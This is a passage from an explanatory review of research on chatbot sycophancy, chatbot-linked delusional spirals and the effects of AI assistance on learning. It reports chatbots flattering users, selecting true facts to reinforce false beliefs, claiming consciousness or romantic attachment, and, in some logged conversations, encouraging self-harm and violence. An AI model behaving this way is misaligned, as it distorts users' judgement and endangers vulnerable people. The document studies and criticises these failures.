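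In two of those experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In a third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. Those who talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves about one point (25%) higher on a seven-point scale of how right they had been, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects in the imagined disputes were larger. In messages participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism.

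The approving chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do, so its level of approval was realistic. But the other chatbot actively disapproved. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because participants often took neutral replies as approval, and no group went without advice. The experiments therefore measure the difference between the effects of approval and criticism, but they cannot show how much of it came from approval making people surer and how much from criticism making them less sure. The researchers suggest that flattered users may be worse off than if they had never asked for advice. This is possible, but they did not test it.

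The content of the reply seems to have affected how right people felt, because a friendly, human tone made no difference, and neither did telling them that the reply came from a person. A flattering friend might do just as much damage, but a chatbot is available to hundreds of millions of people at any hour.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people, using four political topics and four models. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants also came to rate themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. But Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, point out that standard models had no effect on attitudes in these experiments. The changes came from chatbots explicitly instructed to agree with users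 or challenge them.

### An experiment with a no-AI control

Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether ordinary chatbots push people further in the direction they already lean. About 1,500 people each made ten decisions, drawn from 30 tasks that economists often use. For example, they chose how much of $3 to give to a stranger, divided money between a savings account and an investment fund, or estimated a tax bill. After reading about a task, participants said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away or first spent up to four minutes talking to a chatbot. One chatbot imitated a standard consumer product, and another had extra instructions to make people feel confident in their leaning.

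The standard chatbot was sycophantic. It tended to agree with and flatter participants in all 30 tasks, and about 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Even so, it brought people's answers closer together. Without a chatbot, people who leaned towards a high answer chose values 1.03 standard deviations above those chosen by people who leaned towards a low one. After a conversation with the standard chatbot, the gap was 0.81, about a fifth smaller. Both groups moved by similar amounts. The estimated change was towards convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, though only about ten of the changes were clear individually. Only one task, about how much people would pay for two bags of coffee, showed a hint of divergence.

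The researchers described the experiment to 249 academics, mostly from economics, psychology and computer science, and 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people's views further apart. Only 10% predicted convergence as strong as the actual result. The survey had just asked them about sycophancy, which may have made them more alert to its danger.

Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened the effect. With this version, 77% of considerations supported the participant's leaning, and the gap between the two sides was almost the same as with no chatbot. This rules out the explanation that the sides moved closer because people noticed flattery and reacted against it, since more flattery should then have brought them even closer.

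Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot helped mainly by providing information. In tasks with a correct answer, the standard version made people 0.12 standard deviations more accurate. Convergence was also stronger in conversations where the chatbot mentioned more facts or raised more points against the user's leaning. Even if 62% of the points favour one side, the 38% that favour the other may include some that are new to the user.

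They also propose that users expect flattery and allow for it, as an employer does when reading a glowing reference. In their mathematical model, a user who knows how sycophantic a chatbot usually is can correct for the slant and still learn from its answers. Flattery then misleads only when there is more of it than the user expects, or when the user is naive. Consistent with this, people who used AI tools at least weekly converged more than those who used them less. Frequent users differ in other ways too, so this is weak evidence that they had learned to discount flattery.

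Other findings suggest that people are poor at discounting a chatbot's agreement when the subject is their own behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,800 people discussed a personal dispute with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner warning that it was sycophantic, and others saw a longer warning that also described the harm this could do. The warnings changed what participants thought of the chatbot, but did not reduce its influence on them. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and that those who thought a reply more objective were more affected by it.

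People's views can also converge without their judgement improving. Where a task has no correct answer, they may agree more only because they have all moved towards the chatbot's view. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants became more confident in their decisions on these tasks as well, and there is no way to tell whether the extra confidence was deserved.

### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in the comparison groups. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot more sycophantic, the two sides ended up 0.18 standard deviations further apart than with the standard version. This is consistent with the results of Cheng and colleagues on the effect of more agreement compared with less. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested whether people do better with a chatbot than without one, and in that comparison the useful information in the replies can outweigh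 the effect of the flattery.

The harm from praise looks smaller when a sycophantic chatbot is compared with a neutral one. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed personal problems over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were more certain of their views than users of the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than users of the neutral one. They were also no less intellectually humble and no more likely to rate themselves above the average person. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other party in a conflict more than a neutral conversation did.

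Naveed and Fain saw a similar pattern when 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day working week. Participants changed their opinions in about 37% of discussions, with no clear difference between chatbots. Their confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the objective chatbot, compared with 4% for the default and 10% for the strongly agreeable one. The study had only about 50 people per chatbot, so it could easily have missed modest effects on opinion.

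These results suggest that part of the gap in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from criticism making people less sure of themselves. But if people read neutral replies as approval, as Cheng and colleagues observed, comparing a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one will understate the effect of praise.

The tasks also gave the chatbots very different opportunities to help. A chatbot asked about a quarrel cannot supply the other person's side. It can remind the user that there is one, but Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies did this less often. In most of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, the description included the information needed to decide, and the chatbot could do the arithmetic or point out something the person had overlooked. In the number game, participants depended on the chatbot for all new evidence, and the default version seems to have selected evidence that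 fit their guesses. Agreement probably does the most harm when the chatbot contributes little else or controls what the user sees.

Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between their moral tasks and the others, which counts against the idea that sycophancy does harm on ethical questions but not on sums. However, their moral tasks were mostly about sharing money with strangers, and someone defending how they treated a friend has more at stake in being right. The researchers accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects on questions tied to a person's identity.

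The studies also measured different outcomes. Cheng and colleagues asked how right people felt and what they intended to do. Conlon and Schwardmann recorded decisions, most of which affected participants' pay. In their experiment, people became more confident while moving away from their initial leaning, so measuring only confidence could have made the same conversations look harmful.

A chatbot can also affect judgement by making people feel that they don't need to consult anyone else. In a one-off experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, users of a sycophantic chatbot felt 0.26 standard deviations more strongly than users of a neutral one that they had discussed their problem enough. They also expected that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them. Over three weeks, users of the sycophantic chatbot became slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other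 people, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. They did not spend less time with others, so there is no sign yet that they lost the chance to hear a different view.

### Do people want a chatbot that agrees with them?

Companies have a reason to build chatbots that agree with users if users prefer them. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants rated approving replies as 9 to 15% better than disapproving ones, trusted them more, and were 13% more willing to return for advice. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected from an even split. Those who chose it mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. PsyPost's report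 on Rathje and colleagues' experiments, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, also attributes people's enjoyment of a chatbot to validation.

Conlon and Schwardmann found no preference for the more sycophantic chatbot. Their participants rated it less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again, but these differences were tiny. Naveed and Fain found that people liked the objective chatbot less than the default, rating it 0.78 points lower for respect and 0.64 lower for satisfaction on five-point scales. The two agreeable versions scored no better than the default.

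These findings are compatible if ordinary chatbots already agree with people about as much as they want. In the studies that found a preference for sycophancy, the alternative was a chatbot that criticised users or withheld the usual validation. Studies that made a standard model more sycophantic found no increase in demand. Naveed and Fain caution that people may have disliked how the objective chatbot expressed disagreement, and might accept the same criticism if it were more tactful.

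Cheng and colleagues argue that market forces are unlikely to solve the problem, because a company that made its chatbot more critical could lose users. Conlon and Schwardmann's results fit that claim but give less reason to expect the problem to get worse. They sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model made more points for the user's leaning than against it, and this imbalance has shown no clear trend since 2024. Companies can still release a model that is too agreeable, as OpenAI did with a version of GPT-4o that it withdrew in 2025.

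### When warmth causes errors

Developers also train chatbots to sound warm, partly because many people use them for emotional support. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) tested whether this also affects the content of a model's replies. The researchers took real conversations, had a model rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style with the same content, and trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the results. The training involved no raters, so it could not have rewarded agreement the way preference training does.

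On questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, the warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, up from starting rates of 4 to 35%. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief and to about 12 when the user mentioned being sad.

The researchers checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model on one test, so the training had not simply damaged them. Shorter answers explained little of the difference. When the researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold, blunt style, error rates changed by anywhere from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Asking a model to be warm, without retraining it, also raised errors, but less consistently.

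This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding that a friendly tone made no difference, because they changed only the chatbot's wording and kept its verdict fixed. Training for warmth also changed the answers. The rewritten replies used in training were supposed to carry the same information as the originals, yet the models trained on them became more likely to affirm users' false beliefs.

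## Can long conversations with a chatbot entrench delusions?

Most experiments on sycophancy last minutes, but some people talk to a chatbot for hours a day over weeks or months. Journalists and clinicians have described such users coming to believe that they had discovered new physics or that the chatbot was conscious. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a fixed belief that does not change in the face of conflicting evidence. A chatbot can allegedly strengthen a delusion, or even start one, by agreeing with the user and adding detail. The press calls this "AI psychosis", although psychosis is a broader condition that can also involve hallucinations and disorganised thought. There is good evidence that chatbots have encouraged users' delusions and some evidence that this makes an existing illness worse, but very little evidence that it makes healthy people ill.

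*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who became delusional while using a chatbot. López González appears to recount the same case in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. The woman hoped the chatbot could digitally resurrect her brother, who had died three years earlier. The chatbot told her "You're not crazy" and "You're at the edge of something," neither of which contains much that a fact-checker could test.

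A group of psychiatrists in Britain and Germany has proposed that three features of chatbots combine to produce an "amplification spiral": they copy the user's way of speaking, which builds trust; they tailor their replies closely to the user; and they avoid contradiction (Dupré, 2026, *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis*).

### What the chat logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Some sent their logs through an online survey, and others' logs came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group for people who report such harm. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions.

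The researchers wrote descriptions of 28 behaviours, such as a chatbot claiming to be conscious. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored how well each message fitted each description, using the three previous messages as context. On a sample of 560 judgements, it matched the majority of human raters 78% of the time. The researchers read every message it had flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts and rejected 51 of the 133 flagged as violent, so the counts for other behaviours probably include many errors too.

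The paper gives two figures for the share of chatbot messages that were sycophantic in some way, more than 70% and more than 80%. Both overstate the problem because they include messages that summarized what the user had just said (36% of chatbot messages), as good listeners also do. More worryingly, 37.5% of messages gave the user or their ideas grand significance. One user was told that an insight was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". In 21% of messages, the chatbot implied that it had feelings or consciousness. A fact-checker could challenge those claims, so the conversations did contain some factual error, but much of the encouragement was praise and prediction.

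Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot acknowledged their feelings in about two thirds of cases, and discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56%. In about 10% it encouraged or assisted self-harm. In response to the 82 messages about violence towards others, it discouraged violence only 17% of the time. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts, with a third of cases in the introduction and 17% in a later passage. One user wanted to kill employees of an AI company for supposedly killing his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and then, if he still wanted to burn them, do it with her beside him.

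Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message that expressed romantic interest. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may write more romantic messages. The study had no comparison group of users without delusions, so it cannot show whether the chatbots flattered these 19 people more than anyone else. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 with a reputation for flattery.

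### How true statements could produce a spiral

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to test whether a chatbot's agreement could mislead even a perfect reasoner. Batista and Griffiths had shown how one well-chosen example can do so. The new model adds feedback over many rounds, in which the user's changing beliefs affect what the chatbot says next.

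The simulated user starts 50% sure of a false claim, for instance that a vaccine is dangerous. Each round, the user states an opinion, and the probability that they state the false claim equals their current confidence in it. The chatbot then finds two facts. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the false claim, as a report of a rare allergic reaction might. An impartial chatbot mentions one at random, while a sycophantic chatbot that never lies mentions whichever better supports the opinion the user just stated.

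The user assumes the choice was random and updates by Bayes' rule. Each misleading fact multiplies the odds on the false claim by 1.5 (60 divided by 40), and each helpful fact divides them by 1.5. A spiral counts as "catastrophic" when the user becomes 99% sure of the false claim, which takes 12 more misleading facts than helpful ones.

When the user voices the false claim, the sycophantic chatbot mentions a misleading fact 64% of the time, because it can do so unless both facts point to the truth. When the user voices the truth, it mentions a misleading fact only if both are misleading, which happens 16% of the time. An undecided user hears misleading facts 40% of the time, the same as with an impartial chatbot, but a user who is 80% sure of the false claim hears them 54% of the time. Above about 71% certainty, the user hears more misleading facts than helpful ones and tends to drift further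 from the truth. Three misleading facts at the start are enough to push the user past that level. With these settings and no time limit on the conversation, the user's chance of ever reaching 99% certainty in the false claim is under 1% with the impartial chatbot and about 15% with one that always selects facts to please.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. Delusional spirals became significantly more common even when the chatbot was sycophantic in only 10% of its replies. Sycophantic chatbots that could also invent facts caused more spirals, and one that always invented facts to please the user misled half of the simulated users.

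The researchers then simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is from its replies. Such users reached false conclusions much less often, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot. For them, a chatbot that chose which true facts to present was more dangerous than one that made things up, probably because selection is harder to detect statistically. This is a clear theoretical reason to think that eliminating false statements would not eliminate the harm.

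The model shows that such spirals are possible, but not how often they happen to real people. It assumes a single yes-or-no question and a user who learns about it only from the chatbot. A spouse or doctor who disagreed would provide evidence that the chatbot had not selected. The simulated user also starts undecided, whereas few people would start out thinking it as likely as not that they live in a false universe. Spirals became rarer when the user started closer to the truth. The simulated user would also abandon the false claim given enough contrary facts, whereas a person with a delusion, by definition, does not. The model explains how someone could become confident in a mistake, but it leaves out the sleeplessness, isolation and illness that appear in real cases.

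### How many users are affected

The most widely quoted figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Gizmodo calculated that 0.07% of users was about 560,000 people a week. By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the share had stayed the same, about 630,000 of them would have shown such signs.

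OpenAI produced the estimate by writing detailed guides to what such conversations look like, having clinicians review them, and searching real traffic for matches. It calls the result an initial analysis that may change materially, and accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases. Because such conversations are so rare, false alarms can easily outnumber real cases. If one person in 10,000 has a condition and a test wrongly flags one healthy person in 1,000, it will flag about ten healthy people for every person who has the condition. The figure also doesn't show what caused the signs. Some people have psychosis or mania in any given week, and many of them presumably use ChatGPT for the same reasons as everyone else.

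*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations directly and found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of them, and evidence that distortion had occurred in 0.048%. These categories are broader than psychosis, so the figures cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's.

Hospital records give a much lower count. In *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, Bergson and colleagues (2026) searched the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center for terms such as "ChatGPT", and three raters read the notes of patients with psychosis. They classified 28 patients as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) puts the total number of mental health patients over the period at 215,712, so the 28 were about one in 7,700. The search could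 find only cases in which a clinician had recorded the patient's chatbot use, and many clinicians may never have asked about it.

### How newer models respond

OpenAI reported large improvements alongside its estimates. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, an automated grader rated 92% of the updated GPT-5's replies acceptable, compared with 27% for the version released two months earlier. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI wrote both the test and the guidelines it used to train the model, so the automated score mostly shows that the model learned to follow those guidelines. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71 to 77% of replies.

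Outside tests have had less favorable results. In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (Shen et al., 2026), clinicians rated replies from three versions of ChatGPT without knowing which version had written them. All three often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies. According to the JAMA Network summary, GPT-5 did better than the free product, which most people use.

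*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models using chat logs the same researchers had collected. They selected 589 passages, mostly about 20 messages long, from 18 users. They gave each model the real conversation up to one of the user's messages, asked for the next reply, and used GPT-5.1 to score it. In the table, "delusional content" includes endorsing a delusion and claiming to be conscious.

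| | Replies with delusional content | Replies that facilitated harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots in the logs | 86% | 12% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 9% |
| Grok 4.20 (without reasoning) | 70% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16% | under 1% |

The first row is a misleading baseline because the researchers chose passages in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, yet did much better when it answered the same messages again. GPT-5.4 did much better than that second attempt. It also discouraged harm in 63% of the relevant replies, compared with 25% for the original chatbots. But newer or larger models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed attachment to the user or claimed a special relationship more often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (27% compared with 14%). Developers have since replaced several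 of these models.

Models gave worse replies in longer conversations. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30% to 41%. A test that uses one message at a time would miss this. Their own test is limited too, because each model was given a conversation that another chatbot had already led astray, and the model's replies never affected what the user wrote next. If a model had challenged the user's belief on the first day, the conversation might never have reached this point.

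### Does the chatbot cause the illness?

Reports from people who believe a chatbot harmed them cannot show whether long conversations entrench delusions. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts submitted to the Human Line Project, about half of them by relatives, partners or friends. Clinicians judged that 102 described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. People who had used a chatbot through a breakdown but did not blame it had little reason to submit an account. According to the paper, the data cannot show how common such harm is or whether chatbots cause it. The sample may also overlap with that of the chat-log study, which recruited partly through the Human Line Project.

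The timing of reported cases provides weak evidence. In Morrin and colleagues' data, reported harm clustered between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, and ChatGPT gained memory across conversations. At Vanderbilt, 24 of the 28 cases came after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. But more people were using chatbots by then, and clinicians had more reason to ask about them.

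People may also turn to a chatbot because they are becoming ill. Early psychosis often brings sleeplessness, withdrawal from other people and a search for hidden meaning, all of which could lead to long nights of conversation with a chatbot. The illness would then have begun before the heavy chatbot use. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to follow people from before they became ill and compare them with a similar group who used no chatbot or a less agreeable one. No long-term controlled study has done this, and giving a sycophantic chatbot to people at risk would be hard to justify.

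John Torous, a psychiatrist who treats psychosis, expected a wave of patients after the press reports but did not see one. In Harvard's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026), he distinguishes four roles a chatbot can play. It can be a catalyst that triggers psychosis in someone with no history of it, an amplifier that worsens an existing condition, a co-author that helps build a story leading to risky acts, or the object of the delusion. Torous thinks the catalyst role is very rare. If someone developing schizophrenia decides that a chatbot has supernatural powers, taking the chatbot away will probably not stop the schizophrenia.

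Other clinicians put more weight on the chatbot's contribution. The psychiatrists who proposed the amplification spiral argue that AI "may actively co-construct" delusions, unlike the radios and televisions in earlier delusions. Bergson and colleagues call AI psychosis "an infrequent but real phenomenon". However, they classified their patients using Torous's four roles, and their results largely fit his view. The chatbot was an amplifier in 64% of cases and an object in 21%, but rarely a catalyst.

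The two camps therefore disagree more about how much chatbots harm people who are already vulnerable than about healthy users. At Vanderbilt, 61% of the patients with chatbot-linked psychosis were in their first episode, compared with 29% of those who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. They may still be able to doubt their new beliefs at that point, and a chatbot that confirms those beliefs could do more damage then than later. Sheffield advises psychiatrists to ask how much their patients use AI and whether it is keeping them from talking to other people.

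## Does relying on a language model weaken people's own reasoning?

Many people ask chatbots to solve problems or draft reports. This is a form of cognitive offloading, which people have long done with shopping lists and calculators, usually with little harm. But people who hand over the reasoning itself to a language model may become worse at reasoning.

In experiments, people who let a model supply answers tend to do somewhat worse when they first have to work without it, because they have practised less or give up sooner. There is very little evidence that language models erode abilities people already had. In several trials, students who studied with a model learned more than those who studied without one.

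### What a fall in performance can mean

When people do worse after losing access to a model, it may be because they are simply missing a useful tool, because they never learned the skill, or because an ability they once had has declined.

Suppose a student answers 50% of algebra questions correctly in September. With a chatbot the student gets 80% right, and in December, without it, 60%. The student has improved since September, so the fall from 80% to 60% shows only that the chatbot was useful. If a similar student who practised alone scores 70% in December, the chatbot user has missed ten percentage points of improvement. The results would show that the chatbot had weakened an existing ability only if its user scored below 50% in December and the similar student held steady, because people also forget things without a chatbot.

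*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) presents a formal framework for separating the effect of losing access to AI from a lasting change in the person. It defines the lasting effect of using AI as the difference between a person's state after one history of use and the state the same person would have reached after another. Nobody can observe both states, so researchers compare the averages of randomly assigned groups. Both groups take the final test without AI, so its absence can't explain a difference between their scores. Finding out whether a skill declined or was never learned also requires a test at the start.

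### Fractions with an assistant, then without

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in the US. In one, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so a participant who typed "answer?" got a correct reply at once. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Pay did not depend on correct answers, and participants could skip any problem.

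On those three problems, people who had been given the assistant solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the no-AI control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, a threshold that people with the assistant could meet by copying its answers. The exclusions, including a few for inattention, removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only six of the 191 with the assistant, so the control group had lost more of its weakest members.

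A second experiment with 667 people fixed this by testing everyone on three easy problems before the assistant appeared. The control group also had a sidebar of solutions they had already seen, which disappeared when the assistant did. The gap shrank to 0.20 standard deviations, with the assistant group solving 71% of the problems and the control group 77%. The difference in skipping (10% against 7%) could have been due to chance. The gap was larger in a third experiment, which gave 201 people reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college admission test. People who had used the assistant for five questions solved 76% of the next three and skipped 8%, while the control group solved 89% and skipped 1%.

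In each experiment, roughly half of the shortfall in correct answers came from more skipped problems and half from more mistakes. A decline in ability is an unlikely explanation, because people don't usually forget how to subtract fractions in ten minutes. The control group had practised more, and people who had just had instant answers seem to have been less willing to work. The researchers suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. Losing a perfect helper without warning may also be discouraging, more so than losing a list of old solutions.

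At the end of the second experiment, participants with the assistant said how they had used it:

| Use of the assistant | Share of the group | Solved at the end | Skipped at the end | Change in share solved since the first test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% | 13% | −11 points |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% | +5 points |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% | +11 points |
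| Control group (no assistant) | – | 77% | 7% | +1 point |

People who asked for hints did about as well as the control group, and only those who asked for answers did worse. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this doesn't show that asking for hints protects people. Those who ignored the assistant worked under much the same conditions as the control group, yet their solve rate was 12 points higher. Ignoring an assistant cannot have taught them anything, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, even though the groups had not clearly differed on the three easy problems. The same could be true of the people who asked for hints.

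The participants took the final test immediately after they lost access to the assistant, in sessions of about 15 minutes. Grace Liu and colleagues say that their experiments cannot show whether the effect would fade by the next morning or build up over years of daily use.

### Hints at a price

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) varied how much help people used by deducting points for it. Their 124 participants used five logical clues to put six objects in order, earning a point for each correct solution. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without help, then alone again. During the middle period, two of the three groups could ask a simulated AI, which was always right, to reveal the position of one object. Participants in one group lost 0.1 points per request and averaged 6.7 requests, while those in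 the other lost 0.18 points per request and averaged 3.3.

The researchers scored people by how many objects they placed correctly per minute. Every group improved, by 1.95 objects per minute without AI, 1.66 with expensive hints and 1.32 with cheap hints. That order is consistent with easy help slowing learning, but the difference between the cheap-hint group and the group without AI was small enough to be due to chance. In the final period all three groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-hint group took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without AI, which was a clearer difference.

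Participants improved on average, so the study shows no sign of a decline in skill and instead concerns skill that people did not acquire. It also suggests that the amount of help matters less than what people do before they ask for it. People who spent a larger share of their time on a puzzle working before they requested a hint improved more, while the number of requests made no clear difference once the analysis accounted for initial ability and independent effort. Participants again chose when to ask for help, so persistent people may both wait longer and learn faster.

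When the researchers used people's performance in the middle period to predict their performance afterwards, the predictions were too high for those who had used the AI and too low for those who had not. A teacher or employer who saw only the middle period would have misjudged some of these people.

### Learning trials that disagree

Trials in schools and universities last longer and use material that students need to learn. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested GPT-4 with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025). Some students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a tutoring version that used teachers' input and gave hints, and some with only their usual materials. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot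 solved 48% more practice problems than the control group but scored 17% worse on a later test without it. Students with the tutoring version solved 127% more but did no better or worse than the control group on the test.

The 17% loss, one of the most widely quoted results in the field, is less certain than it appeared. The trial assigned whole classrooms to groups, and the data come from only 44 classrooms. Students in one classroom share a teacher, so their scores provide less information than the same number of unrelated scores. Six of the 13 classrooms with the ordinary chatbot had teachers who taught no classroom in any other group, which makes it hard to tell the chatbot's effect from the teacher's.

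Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data with methods suited to a small number of classrooms. Their best estimate was still a loss of about 5 points out of 100, but the plausible range ran from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 1.5. The gains during practice remained. The trial is therefore strong evidence that good results with a chatbot do not guarantee learning, but only weak evidence that the chatbot did harm. Students also took the test minutes after practising, so it did not measure what they remembered later.

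Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a clearly positive result from a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 students in 48 classrooms at 12 schools. For eight weeks, teachers in half of the classrooms used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their mathematics lessons. The teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked through it with Gemini, and the class then discussed what they had learned. On tests that an outside organisation wrote and ran, these classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the other classes, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

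Students who were already good at mathematics gained most. If the relationship Google reports between starting level and gain is linear, a student who started one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06. Google makes Gemini, so it has an interest in the result. The lessons with Gemini also had a set structure and work in pairs, so the result is the combined effect of all three.

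An AI tutor at the University of Maryland seems to have lowered students' grades. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in 2026. In courses where only some sections had the tutor, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations, with weaker evidence. Students with access also participated much less in the course's online learning system, by 0.90 standard deviations. The estimated losses were larger for students who were the first in their family to attend university.

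Other recent trials mostly report gains:

- In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors designed their own uses of AI. Scores on assessments taken without it, typically supervised exams on paper, rose by 0.32 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.06 to 0.59.
- Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave some of 334 university students an AI tutor while they studied a textbook for a test. It raised their scores by 0.23 standard deviations.
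- *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that access to AI during a study session raised test scores by 7 percentage points, from 56% in the control group. Students who had had access were also more likely to break the rules during one of the tests, which may have inflated the gain.
- *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on material for the GRE, an admission test for graduate study.

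### What could explain the split

Whether the model gives answers is the most obvious explanation for the studies' different results, but it cannot be the whole explanation. In Sierra Leone, students sought a direct answer in only 5% of conversations, and Gemini gave a full solution in 2% of its messages. In the fraction experiments, most participants used the assistant mainly to get answers. However, the hint-giving tutor in Turkey produced no gain on the test, and the reanalysis found no detectable difference in test results between that tutor and the ordinary chatbot.

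The effect probably also depends on whether people have anything to learn from the model. Grace Liu and colleagues recruited adults and kept only those who could already do basic fractions, so an assistant could save them effort but they had little to learn from it. Students facing a new economics chapter or an unfamiliar topic in algebra can benefit from an explanation. They may benefit more where other help is scarce, as in Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are in short supply, especially in rural areas.

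The Maryland results also suggest that a tutor may displace other study. If students ask it a few questions and skip the exercises, they may learn less even if every reply is excellent. Students in Sierra Leone had less opportunity to do this because the teacher decided when and for what purpose the class used Gemini. Fischer and colleagues found no such displacement in their experiment, where students had a single 25-minute session and little else to do. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that a researcher involved in the Maryland trial also studied an AI tutor for middle school students. That study offered tentative evidence that a little AI-supported mathematics practice might help struggling students.

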